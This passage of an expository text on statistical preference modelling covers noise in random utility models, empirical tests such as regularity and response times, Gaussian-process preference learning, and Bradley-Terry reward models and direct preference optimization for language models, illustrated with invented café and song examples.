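The interpretation affects predictions once the setting changes. Suppose the café replaces a confusing order screen with a clear one. If the 27 teas were slips and the new screen halves the scale of the noise, tea orders should fall to about 12 in 100. If they were cravings, tea orders should stay at about 27. The owner can't tell from the old data which to expect, but an analyst who has said what the noise stands for has at least made a testable prediction.

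### What a modeller should write down

*Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) is a good example because it states its interpretation before drawing conclusions about welfare. It assumes that the weights a person puts on an option's features differ between people but stay constant across each person's decisions. It treats the remaining random term as a taste shock that changes from one decision to the next, and measures a person's welfare by averaging over those shocks. For Ann's café, that measure would give 1.31, the same as the taste interpretation. Readers who think her tea orders are slips can see which assumption to reject.

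A modeller of tastes could record the following:

- Whether the noise varies between people, between occasions for one person, or both, and how long each draw lasts. A mood might last an hour and a cold might last a week.
- Whether the person knows the shock when she chooses. A craving is known to her, but a mistake about how the tea will taste is not.
- How much of the shock counts towards her welfare: all of it, none of it or some stated fraction. If it is an error, the modeller should also say why it should average zero.
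- Whether the noise is independent across options and equally large for each, and which options probably rise and fall together.
- What the systematic utility measures. It could be her average enjoyment, or it could also include habit and how often she notices the option.
- Which changes to the setting would alter the noise, such as a clearer menu, a longer queue or higher prices.
- What evidence supports these answers, and which of them are only conventions.

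## Testing whether a noise term is enough

People's choices can contradict the assumption that the noise is independent, or that it doesn't depend on the menu. Some results would rule out only the Bradley-Terry model and its close relatives, and others every random utility model. In this section, "simple noise" means noise that is independent across options and occasions and has the same distribution for each option.

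### Two chocolates and a sorbet

Suppose an ice-cream stand sells two nearly identical chocolates and a sorbet. Offered any two of the three, Ann picks each half the time. (These figures are invented.) For a menu of any length, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(x) = exp(v(x)/s) / Σ exp(v(z)/s)

where the sum runs over every option z on the menu. Since each pair splits evenly, all three flavours must have the same systematic utility, and the formula predicts that Ann will choose each a third of the time. The Gumbel distribution isn't essential here. Under any simple noise, three equally valued options are interchangeable, so each must win equally often.

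Now suppose Ann craves chocolate on half of all days and sorbet on the other half, and doesn't care which chocolate she gets. She still chooses evenly between any two options, but from the full menu she chooses sorbet half the time and one of the chocolates the other half.

| Menu | Simple noise | Daily craving |
|---|---|---|
| Either chocolate and the sorbet | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| The two chocolates | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
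| Both chocolates and the sorbet | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

Choices between pairs can't distinguish the simple noise model from the craving model, no matter how many an analyst collects. If the craving model is right, about 65 choices from the full menu would give an 80% chance of rejecting simple noise at the 5% significance level.

The error matters once the menu changes. An analyst who fits the Bradley-Terry model to the full menu will conclude that Ann likes sorbet more than either chocolate, by log 2, or about 0.69. If the stand then drops one chocolate, the model predicts that she will order sorbet two-thirds of the time, but she will order it half the time. The model keeps the ratio between two options' choice rates the same whatever else is on the menu, so it divides the dropped chocolate's orders between the sorbet and the other chocolate.

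One repair is to let the chocolates share part of their noise. In a *nested logit*, the modeller puts similar options into groups, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how independent the noise is within a group. For this menu,

P(sorbet) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

This gives the old answer of a third when λ is 1 and 41% when λ is 0.5, and it approaches a half as λ approaches 0. But the modeller has to decide which options belong together, which is easy for two chocolates and much harder for a chocolate, a strawberry and a swirl of both. The modeller could instead let Ann's weight on a feature such as "contains chocolate" vary from day to day, so that the values of options with the same features rise and fall together. Either way, the random term now contains a hypothesis about what makes flavours similar to her, so the model has become structured.

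A simpler fix is to count the two chocolates as a single option, which works for anyone who doesn't need to know which chocolate will sell.

Failing this test doesn't show that Ann has cravings, because a crowd of customers with fixed tastes, or someone who tosses a coin between chocolate and sorbet, could produce the same rates.

### Why an extra option should never help another

The craving model is still a random utility model, because Ann's cravings don't depend on the menu. All random utility models imply *regularity*, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises how often people choose any of the others.

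To see why, suppose Ann chooses from a menu of grape, cherry and lemon drinks. On any draw of her utilities, she picks grape only if it beats both cherry and lemon, in which case she would also pick it from a menu of just grape and cherry. The draws on which she picks grape from the longer menu are therefore a subset of those on which she picks it from the shorter one, so they can't be more probable. The argument doesn't require independent noise, so regularity holds even when the noise is correlated. It also holds when each draw is a different person, as long as the analyst assigns people to menus at random.

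With three options, regularity is the only restriction that random utility places on choice rates. With four, there are others, such as

P(x from xy) − P(x from xyz) − P(x from xyw) + P(x from xyzw) ≥ 0

The left side is the probability that x beats y but loses to both z and w, so it can't be negative. An analyst with choice rates from many menus can check all such inequalities, but most experiments have tested only regularity.

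The best-known violation is the *attraction effect*, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982. The experimenter adds a decoy that is clearly worse than one option, the target, but not clearly worse than the other, the competitor. Few people choose the decoy, but adding it makes more people choose the target.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found a large effect with gambles in *The Limits of Attraction*. When people could choose a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516, 14% chose the $516 gamble. When the menu also included a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the $516 gamble in both probability and payoff, 28% chose the $516 gamble. No random utility model allows an added option to double another option's share, whatever the distribution of its noise.

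### Decoys that people can see or taste

Frederick and colleagues then showed the same gambles to other people, drawing the chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel instead of printing it as a percentage. The decoy now barely changed the share taking the riskier gamble, which was 24% without it and 26% with it. With a second set of gambles, the decoy raised the target's share from 21% to 37% when the chances were printed, but only from 34% to 35% when they were drawn.

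Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 tests with more natural options, including fruit, jelly beans, popcorn, hotel rooms and films. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted grape Kool-Aid at half strength. An attraction effect would have led more people to choose the normal grape drink when the weak one was included. Instead, the share choosing it fell from 53% to 39%, though this could be chance. None of the 19 tests found a significant attraction effect. They also tried and failed to replicate five published attraction effects that had used less stylised options.

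Averaged equally across the 19 results, about 6% of people chose the decoy and the target's share fell by about 6 percentage points, so the competitor's share stayed about the same. This is what we would expect of a near-duplicate if people's tastes for similar things rise and fall together. Under simple noise, the decoy would have taken about half of its share from the competitor, but the samples were too small to rule that out.

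Adding an option can also break regularity by lowering the target's share and raising the competitor's. When people chose between Penta Water and Volvic Spring Water, 70% chose Volvic. Adding a "Duck Fart Spring Water" cut Volvic's share to 52%. Only 2% chose the new water, so Penta's share must have risen from 30% to 46%. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect and suggest that a bad product can taint others that resemble it. It was the only significant effect of either kind in the 27 studies where people could directly perceive at least one attribute, or learned about it without numbers. One significant result in that many studies may well be due to chance.

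They explain the missing attraction effect by arguing that the effect relies on numerical comparisons. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, and another gets 35 and costs $35,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. A third car gets 36 and costs $42,000, so one more mile per gallon costs $7,000. The second car looks like a bargain because people can compare these rates, but they can't calculate a similar rate of exchange between cherry and grape.

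Frederick and colleagues' television experiments partly support this. When a number described picture quality, adding a cheap, poor set raised the target's share from 33% to 57%, but when a photograph showed the quality, the share fell from 53% to 35%. In a repeat with 4,033 people browsing the web, the target's raw share hardly changed even with numbers (29% without the decoy and 28% with it). The effect appeared only after the researchers assumed that everyone who chose the decoy was clicking at random and subtracted the same number of clicks from the other options. Asking people to rate the photographs before choosing produced a small attraction effect, from 34% to 41%, but asking them to estimate the chances shown on the wheels produced none, so having numbers in mind isn't enough to produce the effect.

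Huber and colleagues replied that the effect requires certain conditions, such as that people notice the decoy is worse and don't already strongly prefer one of the main options. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) describes findings with visual stimuli as inconsistent, with some studies reporting reversals. It also reports that Trendl and colleagues (2021) met all of Huber's conditions in a test with films and found an effect of precisely zero. Rath and colleagues suggest that such failures may come from decoys that were not truly worse than the target and only the target.

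The attraction effect does seem to be real for gambles described in numbers. In *The attraction effect and its explanations*, Castillo (2017) found that it was smaller than earlier work had suggested and varied widely from person to person. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) add that experimenters had shown the effect only where people were nearly indifferent between the main options, which is where it matters least.

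The attraction effect therefore gives an analyst little reason to abandon random utility for flavours, pictures and films. A wine list that gives only prices and critics' scores is more like the experiments where the effect occurs, so it is worth checking whether adding an overpriced bottle to such a list changes what people order.

### Adding noise to utilities or to tastes

Economists often describe a person by a single parameter, such as how much she dislikes risk, and estimate it from noisy choices. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that the usual models can predict more gambling as this parameter rises, even though a higher value means a stronger dislike of gambling.

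In their example, gamble x pays $1 with a 90% chance and $60 with a 10% chance, and option y pays $5 for certain. A standard formula gives m dollars a utility of

u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1−ω)

where ω measures aversion to risk and u(m) = log m when ω is 1. A person prefers the gamble if ω is below about 0.19 and the safe $5 if it is higher. The table shows how often three models predict that she will take the gamble. The first adds logistic noise with a scale of 1 to the difference in expected utility. The second adds it to the difference in dollar value, where a gamble's dollar value is the certain amount she likes equally well. The third adds noise to ω itself, with an invented scale of 0.5.

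| Risk aversion ω | Noise on utility | Noise on dollar value | Noise on ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 4% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 2% | under 0.1% |

With noise on utility, the rate of gambling starts to rise once ω passes about 0.75, and an extremely cautious person gambles almost half the time. This happens because the formula compresses the utilities as ω increases, while the noise stays the same size. The safe option is ahead by 1.27 units at ω = 0.75 but by only 0.22 at ω = 5. As a result, an analyst who observes that someone gambles 33% of the time can't tell whether her ω is 0.32 or 2.

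Apesteguia and Ballester recommend the third model, which they call a random parameter model. The person takes the gamble whenever her ω for that occasion is below 0.19, so a higher average ω always means less gambling. They fitted both kinds of model to data from an earlier experiment with 253 people, and estimated risk aversion at 0.66 with noise on utility and 0.75 with noise on ω. The estimates were further apart among the most cautious people, at 1.46 and 1.87. The same problem can arise when people choose between earlier and later payments, but there the two estimates were nearly identical (0.27 and 0.26).

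Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that Apesteguia and Ballester demand too much. The demand assumes that a more cautious person always prefers the safer option more strongly. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome, but one has slightly riskier good outcomes with the same average. A moderately cautious person prefers the safer gamble. An extremely cautious person cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, so she is nearly indifferent. A model that accounts for strength of preference should therefore predict that she chooses each gamble about half the time.

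Keffert and Schweizer therefore only require the rate to fall when the strength of preference, measured in money, keeps growing. This strength does keep growing in the example with the safe $5, so the model with noise on utility also fails their weaker test. They also find that the problem is much less serious if the analyst estimates a separate noise scale for each person, since the scale can then shrink along with the utilities.

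The result about risk does not carry over to every model of taste. If the model gives each drink its own utility, the drinks share no parameter to test. A weighted sum of features does have such parameters, but it passes the test, because a higher weight on bitterness always makes Ann more likely to pick the more bitter of two drinks.

The problem can return when a taste has an ideal point. Suppose Ann's liking for a coffee depends on how far its sugar is from her ideal amount, and she must choose between one sugar and two. A modeller might represent her liking as minus the squared distance from her ideal, or as a curve that levels off, such as exp(−distance²). With a noise scale of 1, these formulas give different rates for choosing two sugars.

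| Ann's ideal number of sugars | Minus squared distance | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50% |

The second formula breaks Apesteguia and Ballester's rule because it makes Ann less likely to choose the sweeter coffee as her taste for sugar increases. But the formula might still be right, since someone who wants five sugars may find both coffees equally bad. This violation is a reason to ask how strongly people with extreme tastes care about the difference between the coffees, which Ann's choices between one sugar and two would help to answer.

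### When the more popular option isn't the preferred one

Ann can pick x over y more than half the time even when y has the higher systematic utility and the noise averages zero, though analysts usually assume otherwise. Suppose noise raises x's utility relative to y's by 1 with a 60% chance and lowers it by 1.5 with a 40% chance. Its mean is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. If y's systematic utility is 0.5 higher, Ann picks x 60% of the time, when it comes out ahead by 0.5, and y the other 40%, when x is behind by 2. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices would put x's utility about 0.4 above y's.

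Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, note that without assumptions about the shape of the noise, choice rates are no evidence of which option has the higher utility. Lopsided noise can come from the random parameter models that Apesteguia and Ballester recommend. In one example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20, and her attitude to risk varies evenly over a range. She takes the dollar 60% of the time, although the gamble has the higher average utility.

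One proposal is to use the time people take to choose. Psychologists have long known that people decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. In the example with x and y, Ann would choose x slowly, because it is only ever ahead by 0.5, and y quickly, because it is ahead by 2 whenever she picks it. If someone chooses one option more often but does so slowly, it may not be the one they prefer.

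Let p be the share of occasions on which she chooses x. Let F_x(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within t seconds, and F_y(t) the same for y. Her choices reveal that x is at least as good as y if

F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_x(t) for every time t

This means that if the analyst starts a clock at the beginning of each choice, the running total of x choices is never behind the running total of y choices. Here are two invented records of 100 choices, both with 60 coffees and 40 teas:

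| Choices made within | First record: coffees, teas | Second record: coffees, teas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20, 8 | 5, 22 |
| 2 seconds | 45, 25 | 28, 36 |
| 4 seconds | 57, 36 | 52, 40 |
| Any time | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |

If coffee also leads at the times between those shown, the first record reveals that Ann prefers coffee. The second doesn't reveal a preference for either drink, since the condition can only reveal a preference for the more popular one.

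To see why the condition works, let D be the amount by which coffee is ahead of tea on a given occasion, noise included. The average of D is

average of D = ∫ [P(D > d) − P(D < −d)] dd, with d running from 0 upwards

Each response time corresponds to a particular size of difference, and quick choices correspond to large ones. If coffee leads the running total at every time, then for every d, coffee is ahead by more than d at least as often as tea is. The bracket is never negative, so neither is the average. The proof doesn't require knowing how quickly people decide at each size of difference, only that a larger difference means a faster choice. (It also assumes noise without gaps, so the example with only two values stands in for a smoother distribution of the same shape.)

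An analyst can use this to check the noise term. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that whenever the noise is symmetric, as it is in the Bradley-Terry model, the more popular option leads at every time. The second record would therefore rule out the Bradley-Terry model if Ann's speed depends only on how differently she values the two drinks. But she might also choose tea quickly because its button is nearer to her hand or because she reaches for tea out of habit. Swapping the buttons halfway through would control for their position, but not for habit.

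Response times can also help predict choices that nobody has observed. If Ann quickly picks chocolate over a plain biscuit and slowly picks an apple over the same biscuit, she probably prefers chocolate to the apple. Her speed should be measured as the time by which she has chosen the favoured option on half of all occasions, with those when she picked the biscuit included in the total. Under symmetric noise, this is how long she takes when the difference between the options equals its average.

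*Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) reports that this method correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks. In two gambling datasets it correctly predicted 76% and 72% of choices, while no standard model tested exceeded 60% and 59%, respectively. All these predictions assume symmetric noise, so they don't show how well the more cautious condition works when the noise is asymmetric. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added the stronger assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair, in order to predict exact choice rates, the advantage over standard models disappeared.

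The method needs accurate timings of people making the same choice many times. An app might provide these, but a café till can't. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the approach to other things an analyst can't observe directly, such as happiness and willingness to pay.

Even then, the analyst learns only which option has the higher average utility. Whether Ann would be better off always having that option still depends on whether the noise reflects her tastes or her errors.

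### Asking the same question again

Simple noise is drawn separately for each choice, so it shouldn't matter whether Ann chooses again after a minute or a month. If she picks coffee 73% of the time and tea 27%, three choices in one morning should include both drinks 59% of the time. If her cravings last all morning, she should pick the same drink all three times, even though her choice varies from week to week. A small experiment could therefore distinguish lasting moods from simple noise.

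The experimenter should serve only one of the three drinks, chosen at random after Ann has answered. Otherwise she might order tea second because she has just had a coffee.

If people vary their answers to a question they know is being repeated, a change of mood is an unlikely explanation. In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported that people do this with lotteries, and argued that some randomise on purpose. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment with new lotteries and 109 students in Rome. Each student saw the same ten pairs of lotteries four times, unannounced and scattered among the others, and later saw each pair three times in a row, so that the repetition was obvious. The table shows how often a student changed her answer at least once.

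| Type of pair | Four scattered repetitions | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.3% | 20.4% |
| Hard | 38.4% | 27.1% |

Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to inattention in the scattered rounds and regard much of the remaining variation as deliberate. But part of the drop occurs because four choices give more chances to switch than three. Someone who picks her less favoured lottery 10% of the time, independently each time, will vary in 34% of sets of four but only 27% of sets of three. For the hard pairs, this could account for most of the difference.

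Two findings suggest that the remaining switches were deliberate, though both would also occur if students made small errors on pairs they valued almost equally. First, the students rarely switched when one lottery was plainly better than the other, so they weren't pressing buttons at random. Second, students varied their answers to a pair in the later round about 34% of the time if they had done so in the scattered rounds, compared with 19% if they hadn't.

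Manghi and colleagues found that switching was related to conflicts between striking features of the lotteries, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize. They suggest that students explored by occasionally testing the lottery with the more striking outcome. "Exploration" seems an odd description, since students could see the odds on the screen and learned nothing new about a lottery by choosing it. Hedging is another possibility. The experimenters paid for one randomly selected decision in each phase, so a student who varied her answers was in effect randomizing between the lotteries.

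A more direct test is to let people pay a small fee to have the choice made by a coin flip. Someone whose answers vary only because of errors has no reason to pay, though a person might also pay to avoid the effort of deciding.

Lotteries are also a poor guide to how often people would deliberately vary their choices between flavours. A student may find it hard to say whether she prefers a 37.5% chance of 10 to a 12.5% chance of 30, so it is sensible for her to choose each some of the time. Someone who loves coffee and dislikes tea has no such reason to vary her choice. Deliberate variation seems more likely between two dishes that a person likes about equally or can't rank.

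If people do vary their choices on purpose, the Bradley-Terry model can still match how often they pick each option. But it would get the sequence wrong if they alternate, because someone who has just had curry and wants a mixture will pick soup next more often than independent draws predict.

### Choosing which tests to run

An analyst rarely has the data for all five tests. The most useful tests check an assumption that the intended prediction depends on. A café that plans to add a second kind of tea should start with the test on similar options, and one that wants to predict a customer's next order from her last should start with the test on repeated choices.

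| Test | What it needs | What a failure shows | When simple noise passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar options | Choice rates from pairs and from a menu with near-duplicates | Similar options share some of their noise, or people choose a category first | A new option takes orders from all the others in proportion to their shares |
| Regularity | Choice rates with and without an extra option, with people assigned to menus at random | No random utility model fits, because the menu itself changes how people value or compare the options | No option gains from the addition, as in nearly all tests with pictured or tasted options |
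| Monotonicity | A utility formula with a personal parameter, and a calculation of its predicted choice rates | The formula and the noise may not belong together, unless strength of preference really does fade | Each option has its own utility, or utility is a weighted sum of features |
| Response times | Many accurately timed repetitions of one choice | The noise is lopsided, or speed depends on something besides preference | The more popular option leads the running total at every time |
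| Repeated choice | The same question asked in a row and after longer gaps, with only one answer counting | Moods last, or people vary their answers on purpose | People switch equally often at short and long gaps, and past answers don't help to predict the next |

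## Learning a preference from comparisons

After choosing a model of the noise, an analyst still has to estimate the utilities. A computer can do this from a record of which option someone picked from each pair, even if nobody has ever described the taste behind the picks. When the record holds a few answers from one person, the difficulty is learning enough from each answer. It may be hard to say whose preference the estimate describes when the record holds a million answers from strangers.

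### Starting from four songs

In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) start from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over utility functions. The analyst has to specify how similar the options are, but doesn't have to assume that liking rises in a straight line with tempo or any other feature. The utilities of any finite set of songs then have a joint normal distribution in which similar songs tend to have similar utilities.

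Suppose an analyst wants to learn Ann's taste in four songs and describes each only by its tempo in beats per minute. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Before Ann answers anything, every song has an expected utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two songs' utilities is

correlation = exp(−(difference in tempo)² / 800)

which gives 0.88 for songs 10 beats apart and 0.01 for songs 60 beats apart. This distribution is the *prior*.

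The analyst also needs a *likelihood*, the probability of each answer if a given utility function is the true one. With bell-shaped noise,

P(x over y) = Φ(u(x) − u(y))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This *probit* curve looks much like the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve, and here it assumes that the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of every answer gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution over utility functions:

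posterior(u) ∝ prior(u) × Φ(u(winner 1) − u(loser 1)) × Φ(u(winner 2) − u(loser 2)) × …

Ann first picks the ballad over the dance track. Later she picks the folk song over the ballad.

| Song | Tempo | Expected utility after the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballad | 60 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Lullaby | 70 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Folk song | 95 | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| Dance track | 120 | −0.46 | −0.33 |

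The first answer raises the lullaby's estimated utility almost as much as the ballad's because the two songs have similar tempos, even though Ann hasn't compared the lullaby with anything. The model now gives a 71% chance that she would pick the lullaby over the dance track. After the second answer, the lullaby ranks above the ballad because its tempo is between those of the ballad and the folk song. A utility function with a single weight on tempo could not have peaked at an intermediate tempo.

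These figures are exact, but exact calculation gets harder with more answers because the posterior is no longer bell-shaped. Benavoli and Azzimonti write that Chu and Ghahramani approximated the posterior in 2005 and that newer methods draw samples from it directly.

The method requires a description of which songs are alike instead of a description of Ann's taste. If she picked the ballad for the singer's voice, a model that compares songs only by tempo will recommend the wrong slow songs and treat her later answers as noise. It will also fail to predict that she loves a song because it reminds her of a first kiss, unless she compares that song with others herself.

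The noise assumption is easier to replace. Benavoli and Azzimonti present nine models that all use a Gaussian process prior but differ in the likelihood. One assumes that Ann's answers contain no errors, another that she can't notice small differences in utility, and others add noise or allow several conflicting utilities. They also describe methods that predict which of two options she will prefer without using utilities. Such a method can represent a circular preference, like the one among the boxes of Christmas ornaments, but it needs much more data to learn that most preferences are transitive.

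### Choosing the next question

A library of 1,000 songs contains 499,500 pairs, so the analyst has to choose which to ask about. The pair whose answer is hardest to predict is not always the best choice. After Ann's first answer, that pair is the ballad and the lullaby, with a 52% chance that she will pick the ballad. These songs are so alike that their utilities probably differ very little, so her answer would be mostly noise.

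A better rule, which Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, looks for questions where the answer is uncertain because the utilities are unknown. It scores each question by

information = H(average predicted answer) − average of H(predicted answer)

The averages run over the utility functions that are still plausible. H is entropy, which is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the analyst knew Ann's utilities exactly.

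| Next question | Chance of the likelier answer | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Ballad or lullaby | 52% | 0.09 bits |
| Ballad or dance track again | 73% | 0.24 bits |
| Ballad or folk song | 65% | 0.30 bits |

The analyst therefore asks Ann to compare the ballad and the folk song, and this gives her second answer. Repeating the first question is more useful than it may seem, because it helps show whether her first answer was a slip. These judgments depend on how noisy the analyst assumes Ann's answers are. If they are noisier than that, the analyst will repeat questions too rarely and trust single answers too much.

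### Training a reward model

Developers of language models use the same kind of data on a much larger scale. They show people a prompt and two responses, ask which is better, and train a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to score responses so that the preferred one comes out ahead. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the network's score and σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a noise scale of 1. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The push to widen the gap, meaning the preferred response's score minus the other's, has a strength of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.88 when the preferred response is behind by 2 and 0.12 when it is ahead by 2.

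The developer can then train a language model to write responses that score highly. *Direct preference optimization* skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A response's score is how much more likely the model is to write it than it was before this training.

Only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, because adding 100 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A story that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better liked than a recipe that scores 2 on another. An ordinary reward model also gives a single score where a Gaussian process gives a range, so two equal scores might reflect thousands of evenly split comparisons or no relevant comparisons.

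### A divided crowd and a wavering person

Suppose 60 of a café's 100 customers always prefer coffee to tea and the other 40 always prefer tea. A reward model trained on one answer from each customer minimises its loss when it scores coffee log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than tea. It would learn the same difference from one customer who picks coffee on 60 mornings out of 100.

A gap of 0.41 looks like a mild preference, which may be right for the woman but is wrong for all 100 customers. A machine that serves the higher-scoring drink will give 40 people a drink they never want. Asking everyone twice would reveal the difference, because only the woman would sometimes change her answer.

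With three drinks, the pooled model can get the order wrong. Suppose the café also sells cocoa. The 60 coffee drinkers rank coffee first, tea second and cocoa last, and the other 40 customers rank tea first, cocoa second and coffee last. Coffee wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other drinks. Tea wins 40% of its comparisons with coffee and all of its comparisons with cocoa, for an average of 70%. If the café asks about every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives tea the highest utility, although most customers prefer coffee to either of the other drinks.

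Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They called it "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but isn't given to the model, such as who is answering. They proved that standard training then ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. To address this, they estimated a spread of scores for each response, so that a divisive response looks different from one that everybody finds mediocre.

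### What the model recovers when its assumption is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat the comparisons themselves as the starting point instead of assuming that true scores exist. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a set of choice rates only if the odds for each pair are a ratio of two numbers, one for each option. The odds must therefore multiply:

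odds(coffee over cocoa) = odds(coffee over tea) × odds(tea over cocoa)

The café's customers fail this test. Their odds of choosing coffee over tea are 1.5, and they always choose tea over cocoa, so their odds of choosing coffee over cocoa should be infinite, but they are also 1.5.

When the condition fails, training still finds an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley-Terry model whose choice rates are closest to the real ones, measuring the distance for each pair by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

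p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the real rate and q is the model's. The average gives each pair a weight equal to its share of the comparisons, so the result depends on which questions the analyst happened to ask. The table shows the two best fits for the café, one with equal numbers of questions about each pair and one where eight questions in ten are about coffee and tea.

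| Pair | Customers' real rate | Fit with equal questions | Fit with mostly coffee and tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee over tea | 60% | 42% | 57% |
| Tea over cocoa | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Coffee over cocoa | 60% | 78% | 82% |

The customers are the same in both fits, but tea is the favourite in the first and coffee in the second. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not correct either fit.

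Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley-Terry model will fit. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, the choice rates always have the required form, and the score of a response is

r = log(its frequency among preferred responses / its frequency among rejected ones)

A developer can get a perfect fit by taking the "good" responses from one generator and the "bad" ones from another. That fit is no evidence of anybody's taste, because the scores only reflect how the two generators differ.

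Pukdee and colleagues find that, even when the model is right, the number of comparisons it needs depends on how large the gaps between options are and how well the comparisons connect the options. In an extreme case, a café that compares hot drinks only with hot drinks and cold drinks only with cold ones will never learn how much its customers like coffee relative to lemonade.

### Noise that differs between prompts

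Analysts can't separate the size of a preference from the amount of noise using choice rates alone, so they fix the noise scale by convention. This is harmless if the scale is the same everywhere, but people may answer more erratically about some prompts than others. Suppose a preference between two recipes has size 1 and noise scale 1, and a preference between two jokes has size 2 and noise scale 2. A reward model that assumes a scale of 1 throughout will estimate both preferences at size 1, which is half the true size for the jokes.

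Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise scale vary with the prompt. To separate the scale from the gap, they use a second kind of answer, in which people also say how strongly they prefer the better response. Each strength rating becomes a margin m, and in their main model the comparison score is

score = (gap in reward − m) / scale

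They prove that such margins can identify the scale for a prompt, but only if they don't fit together too neatly. Suppose the comparison scores are known and a prompt has three responses, with a margin of 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C. Add the scores for those two pairs and subtract the score for A over C. The unknown rewards cancel, which leaves

(margin of A over C − 2) / scale

If A's margin over C is 3, the expression equals 1 divided by the scale, so the scale is known. If the margin is 2, the expression is zero whatever the scale is.

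Khorasani and colleagues can't apply this result directly because most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses. Instead, they train a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. They warn that its output may reflect unclear instructions, difficult tasks or errors in their own models, as well as noisy annotators.

The best version, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, beat ordinary direct preference optimization in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on another. This is encouraging, but another reward model scored those comparisons. That version also used the strength ratings and corrected for response length, so the varying noise scale may explain only part of the improvement.

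### Conflicting priorities in one person

One person's answers can also hide several preferences. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who judge an automated decision rule by more than one priority. Someone might want a self-driving car to save as many people as possible and also to protect her family. She may have no answer she would stand behind if asked whether the car should spare 1,000 strangers or her mother. If she has to choose, she may answer arbitrarily, and a Bradley-Terry model will represent the conflict as noise around a near-tie.

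This resembles the case of the drinker for whom coffee scores higher on one utility and tea on the other. Flanigan and Si add a second problem, that some priorities concern the whole rule rather than any single case. Someone who doesn't want the car to harm one group disproportionately can't say whom it should spare in one case without knowing whom it spares in others.

Tastes can work this way too. Suppose Ann wants an evening's playlist to be half slow and half fast. When asked about one slot at a time, she picks a slow song half the time, so the fitted model gives slow and fast songs equal utility. A player that follows these utilities might choose twenty slow songs in a row, because the model has no penalty for doing so. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't detect the most extreme priorities of this kind at all, even if the analyst suspects they exist. Ann would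 have to compare whole playlists or state the rule herself.

They also show that the usual score-based random utility models, including Bradley-Terry, are the special case of their model in which neither problem arises. In simulations, forcing undecided people to answer reduced accuracy greatly on some measures and modestly on others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed. This makes sense because "I can't decide" indicates that the options are close or in conflict, while a forced choice indicates only which one is ahead. Real people might also say they can't decide just to avoid deciding.

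### When the wrong noise curve does less harm

Some false assumptions about noise matter less. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) learn an expert's beliefs by asking her which of two possibilities is more likely. They assume that noise affects her answers and that her utility for a possibility x is log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density she assigns to x.

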